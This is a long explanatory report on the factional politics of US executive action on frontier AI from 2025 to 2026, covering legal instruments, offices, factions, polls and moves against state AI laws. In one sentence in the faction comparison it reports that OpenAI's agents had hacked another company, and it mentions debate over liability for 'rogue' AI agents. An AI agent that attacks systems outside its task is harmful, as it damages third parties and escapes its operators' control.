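# Factional politics of US executive action on frontier AI regulation

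## Who in the US executive decides on frontier AI, and with what powers?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Congress has passed no general law on such models, and no federal agency has overall charge of them. The president, his White House staff and several departments make decisions about them using statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as buying equipment, controlling exports and preparing industry for war.

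On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked the AI safety order of his predecessor, Joe Biden. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, that order had asked developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with potential military uses. But on 12 June 2026, his Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

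The two decisions are easier to reconcile legally than politically. On his first day, Trump revoked a presidential order but left every statute in place, including the 2018 export law on which the June directive was based.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to the departments under him. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but courts and Congress have long accepted that presidents can. An order has legal effect only if it draws on a power the president already holds (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). That power must come from Article II of the Constitution or from a delegation by Congress.

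The leading case on executive orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* traces the rule that an order must rest on the Constitution or an act of Congress to Justice Hugo Black's opinion in that case. Judges today lean more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which treats presidential power as strongest where Congress has authorised the act, uncertain where Congress is silent, and weakest where the act goes against Congress's will.

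A president can use an executive order to tell the Treasury to design a testing scheme or to tell prosecutors which crimes to prioritize. Without a statute, he cannot force a private company to hand over a model, and he cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the administration's main order on frontier models, stays within these limits. It instructs agencies but only invites developers to cooperate. Even the instructions to agencies depend on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities for which the Treasury had not specifically requested funds.

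Two clauses of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) bear on what happened ten days later. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Section 5(a) preserves the authority departments already hold by law, including Commerce's power over exports, so section 3(c) did not rule out all compulsory controls.

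Executive orders are easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order on AI less than 15 months later, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). There are also few enforceable checks on how orders are drafted. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to the White House budget office and then to Justice Department lawyers, but Richards notes that presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence. Orders with general legal effect must be published in the Federal Register, while those that bind only federal agencies and officials need not be. The main statute on judicial review of agencies does not cover the president, so challengers usually sue the officials who carry out an order.

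### The offices and what each controls

The president makes the final decision, and he has intervened personally on AI. He called off the signing of an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 on the day it was due to take place, telling reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, is closest to him. She runs no AI programme, but the order requires agencies to consult her office, among others, on the testing framework. They do so through the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. His influence comes from taking part in most of the relevant discussions, and he doesn't license anything himself.

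The Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, also has a consulting role. The president has a separate advisory council on science and technology, co-chaired by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the administration's former "AI czar". The council can only advise, but formal power is a poor guide to influence here. The lobbying firm BGR attributes the cancelled signing, which it dates to 21 May, to concerns that Sacks reportedly raised (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

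The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, has the most direct power over developers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with their developers. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consultative role under the June order.

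That order gave the leading roles to other agencies. The Treasury heads the vulnerability clearinghouse and designs the testing framework jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. The NSA director decides which systems count as a "covered frontier model", meaning a model with cyber capabilities advanced enough to fall under the framework. He uses classified benchmarks, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies.

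The Pentagon has a say over AI models it does not buy because the NSA is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. It also has influence as a customer, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth can also exclude suppliers, and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic over its contract.

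Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became Director of National Intelligence in August 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* describes the post as principal intelligence adviser to the president and coordinator of the intelligence agencies. Those agencies had wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive of 5 June on AI in national security, gives an earlier sign of how the administration divides the work. It is addressed to fifteen officials, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director, but not to the Commerce Secretary, whose department acted against Fable and Mythos a week later.

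The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both investigate AI companies without a statute about AI. The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime, and the June order directs it to prioritise cases in which the culprits use AI. It also litigates against state AI laws; the law firm Pillsbury notes that it intervened in a suit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In November the department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. Its duties include taking over the work of an AI task force formed in January, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The FTC, under Andrew Ferguson, enforces consumer-protection and competition law and can compel companies to answer written questions about their business.

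Since October 2026, a single committee, the Super Intelligence Force, has brought most of these offices together. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump announced it on 4 October, with Clayton as chair. The vice chairs are Michael, Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles among the members. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027.

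No statute backs the Force, so any power to compel companies must come from the departments its members run. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents "will not be tolerated". It also reports that, according to the White House, the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Michael is to build the system through which companies report breaches and hacks. Clayton and Cairncross are responsible for the White House accord, a pledge by AI companies launched on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed under the pledge to hire external auditors by the end of December.

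### The legal instruments

The executive can use each of the instruments below without a new vote of Congress, either because Congress has already delegated the power or because the company consents. Only one requires the president to declare an emergency. The instruments differ most in how much the public can see.

A voluntary testing agreement lets the government examine a developer's model, often before release. It does not require an emergency or public notice, and the developer can decline. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Under the framework in the June order, the government can get access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with "other trusted partners",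 which happens before public release.

A procurement ban is an order from the president or an agency head that stops agencies from buying or using a supplier's products. It does not require an emergency, and if it binds only agencies, it may not have to be published in the Federal Register. Agencies must still follow procurement law when they carry it out. Trump announced the ban on Anthropic's products on social media on 27 February 2026. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) pointed out at the time that neither his post nor Hegseth's on the same day cited any legal authority.

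A supply-chain risk designation is a Defense Department finding that restricts the use of a supplier's products in military contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* records that the department designated Anthropic under two statutes. One of them, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers military procurement. According to the law firms Goodwin (2026) and Mayer Brown (2026), it requires the secretary to find in writing that the designation is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to notify the relevant committees of Congress. The committees have no vote on the designation. The secretary may limit disclosure if he finds that disclosure would be more dangerous than secrecy.

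The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can apply more broadly, potentially to all federal contracts, according to Lawfare. An interagency council administers it. Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk* describes the council's procedure, which gives the company 30 days to respond and a right of review in the federal appeals court in Washington. Neither law requires an emergency.

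Export controls require a company to get a federal licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. They also cover the "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in a San Francisco office, unless that person has permanent residence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce these powers permanently, and Commerce can use them without an emergency. General rules appear in the Federal Register, but Commerce can also "inform" a single company by letter that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the government does not publish such letters. The June directive to Anthropic was one of them. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026)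 reports that the directive was new because it controlled the mere use of a model. Commerce had withdrawn it by the end of the month, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders first, fund production, and collect information from industry for national defence. The president can use its main powers without a declared emergency, though Congress has to renew the act periodically. New rules under the act normally go out for public comment, but a demand to a single company does not have to. The administration threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. According to Lawfare, it then apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation and the ban.

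Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the president may block or restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The president must send the declaration to Congress, publish it in the Federal Register, and keep Congress informed afterwards. In the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), for example, Trump reported the revocation of Biden's AI order to the Speaker of the House under IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act.

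### Decisions from January 2025 to November 2026

The table includes chip exports because Commerce controls them under the same statute it used on Anthropic's models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports the two chip decisions. Four of the thirteen entries fall in a six-week period in May and June 2026.

| Date | Decision | Who acted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
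| 20 Jan 2025 | Revokes Biden's AI safety order | President | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | Announces withdrawal of Biden's "AI diffusion" export rule | Commerce | Just Security |
| Dec 2025 | Agrees to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | Administration | Lau and colleagues |
| 9 Jan 2026 | Announces an AI task force | Justice | National Law Review |
| 27 Feb 2026 | Ban on federal use of Anthropic's products; supply-chain risk designation announced | President, Pentagon | Congressional Research Service |
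| 5 May 2026 | Announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Commerce | Axios |
| 21 May 2026 | Cancels signing of a draft order on frontier models | President | BGR |
| 2 June 2026 | Signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary pre-release review | President | Federal Register |
| 12 June 2026 | Export control directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce | Mayer Brown |
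| 30 June 2026 | Ends that directive | Commerce | Digital Policy Alert |
| 29 Sept 2026 | "Super intelligence" order and voluntary accord with AI companies | President | Robles |
| 4 Oct 2026 | Announces the Super Intelligence Force | President | CBS News |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres | Commerce | Lau and colleagues |

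## Which factions compete over AI policy, and what does each want?

The officials who hold these powers disagree about when to use them, and so do the executives, senators and commentators around the president. They fall roughly into four groups. Accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as possible with little government involvement. China hawks care more about denying China access to American chips, models and know-how than about commercial freedom. Oversight advocates are senior officials who want the government to know about powerful models and be able to act on their risks, mainly the risk of cyberattacks. The populist right distrusts large technology companies and wants limits on AI to protect workers, children and communities.

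Nobody formally belongs to any of these groups, and some people fit into two. The evidence is also uneven. Sacks and the populists argue their case in public, while most of what is known about Hegseth's, Michael's and Cairncross's views on AI rules comes from what unnamed officials told reporters.

### Accelerationists

David Sacks did more than anyone to set this group's agenda. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it as moving fast, removing regulation and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that when Sacks addressed G20 ministers in early September 2026, he opposed any new regulator for AI because "a thicket of laws" already applies to it.

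Sacks objects to government review mainly because of the delay. He and industry leaders warned Trump that the 90 days in a draft of the June order would be an eternity in frontier AI, and that American companies would lose time to China. Sacks doesn't claim that the models are harmless. In May he told Fox Business that "we need to take steps now to harden our systems", as Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports. In September he said that companies are responsible for keeping control of their products, and that existing law on fraud and product liability is largely enough for now.

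The best-known outside voices are Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned on 12 November. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a September Wall Street Journal account republished by Hindustan Times, lists both among those who frequently urge Trump to regulate AI lightly. Zuckerberg sits on the president's science council with Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen. Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's resignation in its announcement, but Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) notes that the board had been looking into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board said it had no reason to believe that company or national-security secrets had been compromised. It is unclear whether Huang still has influence with Trump now that he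 has left Nvidia.

The group's allies inside the government include Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Baasch as the person who carries on Sacks's work in the White House.

Accelerationists mostly want restraint from the president, with no new regulator and no long reviews, but they want him to act against state AI laws. Sacks was the architect of the December 2025 order against those laws, according to another Journal article, published in Hindustan Times as *The Political Skirmish Over Trump's AI Order Is Just the Beginning*. He has also given his blessing to a midterm election operation of more than $100 million that backs Trump's AI agenda and targets candidates who favour tougher rules.

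### Sacks's roles and his investments

Sacks served as AI and crypto "czar" for the first year of the term as a special government employee. The Office of Government Ethics required his venture firm to sell some of its AI holdings but let it keep others. In March 2026 he left to become co-chair of the advisory council. He kept his access without the day-to-day role, as the cancelled signing in May showed.

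Sacks's firm has a portfolio worth billions of dollars, including stakes in Elon Musk's SpaceX and many AI startups. The Journal reports that some administration officials privately researched his businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation. It does not report what they found or include a reply from Sacks to the suggestion. The article's main point in his favour is that the ethics office set the terms of his service. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the wider practice of listening to investors and executives, telling Basu that Trump's open line to technology leaders had helped widen America's lead.

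Sacks's financial interest gives colleagues who lose arguments to him a reason to discount his advice, and the officials who looked into his businesses seem to have been doing so. The interest does not show that he is wrong or that money motivates his arguments. An investor who sincerely believed in fast, unregulated development would probably hold much the same shares.

### China hawks and the Pentagon

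In May 2026, Politico reported that Hegseth and Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and exploiting software flaws. They feared that rivals such as China could misuse such models. A senior White House official called the two men "AI hawks who are afraid of it" (quoted in The Daily Beast), and another official said Hegseth thought the voluntary plan did not go far enough. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) gives a full summary of the Politico report.

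These descriptions come from White House officials who were disputing the order with the Pentagon, which declined to comment. So it is reasonably clear that Hegseth wanted more than voluntary review, but much less clear what he would have replaced it with.

The Pentagon wants to keep the newest AI models from adversaries but adopt them quickly itself. An anonymous defence official said in August that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

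Members of Congress who are hostile to China often reach the opposite conclusion from Hegseth's. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both argued for continued AI development. Scott said the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and Ernst warned against falling behind China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative commentary on the hearing, used the same rivalry to argue against making AI companies liable for hacking by their systems.

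### Oversight advocates

Mythos was the turning point for Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross. Officials knew of the model in February, and by April they were worried about what it could do to critical infrastructure. One senior official described it to the Journal as a "red flashing light". Bessent particularly feared that AI-led attacks would wreak havoc on the banks.

Bessent has publicly made the case for oversight. "Our charge in the U.S. government is maintaining safety," he said in May, and he described policy as a "calculus" between innovation and safety, according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026). Wiles has said less. Her best-known statement is that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners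 in AI Race* (2026), but that is equally consistent with an accelerationist position. The evidence that she wants oversight comes from colleagues, one of whom told Politico that she was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road".

In the spring, the group asked Trump only for voluntary review of new models before release. The official who described the plan to Politico said all the companies had agreed to comply. After the cancelled signing, Wiles and Bessent persuaded Trump to sign a slimmer version. Since then, they have met other officials almost daily to discuss risks and possible guardrails, and have tried to persuade the president to take a more hands-on approach.

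Bessent and Cairncross agree more on the aim than on who should be in charge. Cairncross's office began working with the AI companies at the end of April, but in May *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) described Bessent's frustration with the slow pace. By June, Axios' sources said Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The White House said the two were working closely together.

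### The populist right

Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former White House strategist, told NPR in September that he and Trump were "going to have to disagree" on AI. NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) reports that he wants regulation without a halt to American AI development. He asks Trump for immediate executive action, followed by legislation and perhaps a body like the Atomic Energy Commission. He wants to start with the president because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", as he told a Washington event (Shepard and Birnbaum, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, 2026).

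Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants to regulate AI through legislation and lawsuits. He argues that AI systems are products. If a company makes one recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, he said on 30 September, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that the bill he has outlined would make companies liable for recklessly designed AI agents and users liable for deploying them recklessly. He took no position on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

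An earlier Hawley bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further than anything the oversight advocates are known to have proposed. The bill, which he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deploying them. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a libertarian article in Reason, says the bill would let the department nationalise a model it judged dangerous enough, and objects that fewer people would then try to advance the technology. Hawley's bill to keep AI companion chatbots away from minors has wider support, including from the Republicans Katie Britt, Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee.

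Bannon and Hawley both distrust AI executives who ask for regulation. Bannon thinks new rules could give the largest companies a "moat" against competitors. Hawley answered "no, no, no" to proposals that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law or let them help write the rules.

Other Republicans joined this side to defend state powers. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman, and 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida fought the December order for similar reasons and wrote that AI was likely to magnify the flaws of human nature.

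The populists have had more success in Congress than in the White House. An anonymous source told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that nobody in Humans First, a populist group, had any access to or influence in the White House. This is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with Bannon having to appeal to Trump through interviews.

### Two arguments from China

Accelerationists and China hawks both start from rivalry with China. The accelerationist argument can be set out like this:

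1. Chinese developers are close enough behind to overtake American ones. This is factual, and anyone can test it by running both countries' models on the same tasks over time.
2. The country that leads in AI will gain a large and lasting advantage. Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is a forecast, and nobody can check it in advance.
3. Government review or regulation would slow American developers enough to endanger the lead. This is testable for any given rule, by measuring the delay.
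4. China would not slow down in return. This is a claim about another government's behaviour, which negotiation could test but has not yet settled.

So the president should leave American developers alone.

The hawks' argument needs different premises:

1. The best American chips and models are better than anything China can make for itself. This is factual and testable.
2. Chinese developers depend on buying, copying or stealing them. This is also factual, though the people who know most about it have reasons to hide it.
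3. Controls would stop most of that traffic at a tolerable cost. Whether they stop it is testable after the event, by tracking smuggling, lost sales and lost staff. What counts as tolerable is a judgement.
4. Denying China the technology is worth more than the money and speed America gives up. This is a judgement about priorities.

So the president should restrict who can have the chips and models.

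Policymakers can accept both conclusions and build quickly at home while keeping the results from China. The two goals conflict when a control reduces American companies' sales or slows their work. The main factual question is how much China depends on American technology. If Chinese developers can keep up without it, controls will achieve little and speed matters more, but otherwise controls will delay them and there is less need to hurry.

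Bannon told NPR that "we give them everything", so cutting China off would let Washington "take our time" over regulation. "Everything" is surely too strong. Chinese firms now publish many of the open models that users can download and adapt, which the government's review process exempts, according to the Inquirer. These models show that Chinese developers are capable, but not whether they could have managed without American chips. Bannon also wants to expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies, and the likely loss of talent is easier to see. In a Carnegie Endowment study cited by NPR, 87 of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions years later.

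The accelerationists' evidence also has a gap. Lawfare records that when Trump cancelled the May signing, he said that America was "leading China" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Whether a short review would threaten the lead depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay, and he estimated neither. The delay can now be measured, since *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been through the voluntary review.

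### Three camps in May, two in September

Politico's report in May described three camps inside the White House and Pentagon. The Journal's account in September described two, and Curi's article for Axios in October divided the factions differently from both.

| Person | Politico, May 2026, via TechCentral.ie | Wall Street Journal, September 2026, via Hindustan Times | Curi, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
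| Sacks | Lighter regulation | Light touch | Wary of regulation and slowdowns |
| Wiles and Bessent | Middle camp, for voluntary review | More scrutiny | Some oversight |
| Cairncross | Caught in the middle | More scrutiny | Not mentioned |
| Hegseth | Tighter restrictions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Michael | Tighter restrictions | Not mentioned | With Sacks |

Wiles and Bessent appear to move from the centre of the debate to the side that wants more government action, partly because the two outlets compared them with different people. Politico compared them with Hegseth, who wanted more action than they did. The Journal left out the Pentagon and added Zuckerberg and Huang, who wanted less. Their views may also have changed. By September OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, and the daily meetings suggest that officials wanted more action than they had in May.

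Michael's faction is harder to identify. He may have changed his mind between May and October, or he may have held both views all along, since an official can want to keep powerful models away from China and still oppose rules that slow American developers or favour the biggest ones. Neither report quotes him, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

Other reporters saw a contest between institutions. In May, The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a three-way fight among the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry factions. This division usefully includes Lutnick, who fits none of the four groups well. He signed the June directive against Anthropic, but in September he hosted AI executives at a summit where the administration promoted light regulation. Axios' sources described a rivalry between his department and Kratsios's office for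 influence over AI policy, which a White House spokesman called "fake news".

### Vance, Musk and others who fit badly

Vice President Vance began close to the accelerationists. In Paris in February 2025 he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?* But UnHerd (2025) pointed out that Vance promised in the same speech to "center American workers", which is closer to Bannon's language. By September 2026, the Journal reported, he was among the officials worried about attacks on local water and power utilities. The same week, he told reporters that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He said the administration had some concerns and wanted to regulate smartly. His position combines the oversight advocates' fear of attacks with the populists' suspicion of the companies, and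 commits him to very little.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Musk, the founder of xAI, agreed in September with a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slower pace of development. Weeks earlier, Musk had joined Zuckerberg and Huang in urging Trump to reject an industry-funded regulator. The executives reportedly objected that such a body might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with xAI. Musk could therefore support slower development and still oppose a regulator that might empower his rivals.

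Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system for AI models like the one for new medicines, but within days he told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". Some Republicans who support binding rules are not populists like Bannon. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, for example, sponsors the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

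Trump is closest to the accelerationists, and has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded from the June order that the accelerationists "still rule the roost". The export control directive that followed is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

### What Republican voters say

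In polls, Republican voters are closer to the oversight advocates and populists than to Sacks. The clearest result is from Georgia, where the University of Georgia surveyed 1,000 likely voters by telephone on 7–15 October 2026. The survey asked whether the US government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats said it should.

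National polls show the same pattern. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a survey of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, in which 77% of Republicans said regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose careful development, and two in ten chose rapid advancement. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favor speed, but most Republicans still chose careful development.

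Republicans are more divided on poll questions that don't force a choice. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that about half of Republicans thought AI was developing "too fast", compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important.

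The Georgia and Fox polls have an overall margin of error of about three points, and a larger one for Republicans alone. Trust in the current government may also affect the answers. In January, 57% of Trump's "MAGA" supporters had confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, compared with 36% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), which surveyed 1,005 registered voters. "Regulation" is also a broad term, so a Republican who wants more of it may be thinking of chatbots for children and have no view on whether the government should test frontier models before release.

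## What has the administration done to prevent AI regulation?

The administration has worked against both the federal AI rules it inherited from Biden and the AI laws that states have passed. It dismantled most of the federal rules within months, but the state laws have been much harder to remove. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding them, and no court had struck one down at the administration's request.

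### Biden's order and its replacement

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda in a single list, including Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI safety order. The list included no reason specific to AI. Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of risky systems share safety-test results with the government before release, according to a Reuters story in Arab News, *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026). This requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

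Three days later, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), or Executive Order 14179, replaced Biden's order. It set a policy of "global AI dominance" and directed three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

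This was a review and not a blanket cancellation, so a good deal survived. The AI Safety Institute, which tested models under Biden, continued as CAISI. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that Biden's separate order on AI infrastructure, issued in his last week, stood until July 2025. Biden's safety order had also amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Trump told the Speaker in the White House letter reporting the revocation that this emergency "remains in effect".

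### Vance in Paris

Vance explained the new policy to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that its growth should favour workers. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection.

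Vance's speech at the summit didn't repeal any regulations, and its practical effect was mostly diplomatic. He refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to a Reuters report cited by Deseret News (2025).

Vance did leave room for government action on security. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and that the administration would "block such efforts full stop" (Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). China hawks could support that passage, and accelerationists could support the rest of the speech.

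### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, after Executive Order 14179 called for a plan within 180 days. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, credits the plan to Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. The plan aimed to loosen environmental rules that slow construction and to expand AI exports to allies. It also suggested that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, an idea that returned in stronger form that December.

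The plan combined deregulation with measures to address AI's risks. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, the plan included concerns that AI could help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also made three recommendations on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The plan called for CAISI to work with frontier developers to evaluate the national-security risks of their models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The administration had therefore endorsed government testing of frontier models nine months before Mythos alarmed its senior officials.

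But these were recommendations, and no developer was required to take part. The government has also under-resourced the testing. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI, since renamed again, had $10 million a year and no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

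### The moratorium that failed

With most of the federal rules gone, the states became the main source of binding AI law. The first attempt to block state laws went through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

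Fewer senators opposed the idea than the vote count suggests. A compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about children's safety, had just collapsed, and Cruz himself then voted to remove the provision. But the vote does show that no bloc of Republicans was willing to publicly support a moratorium in that form.

Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws tried again in the autumn. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the ban, citing the risks to children (Weaver and Cease, *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*). Trump acted by executive order the following month.

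### How the December 2025 order works

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, directs federal agencies to use their existing powers to pressure states. The order cannot cancel a state law itself, because preemption normally has to come from Congress.

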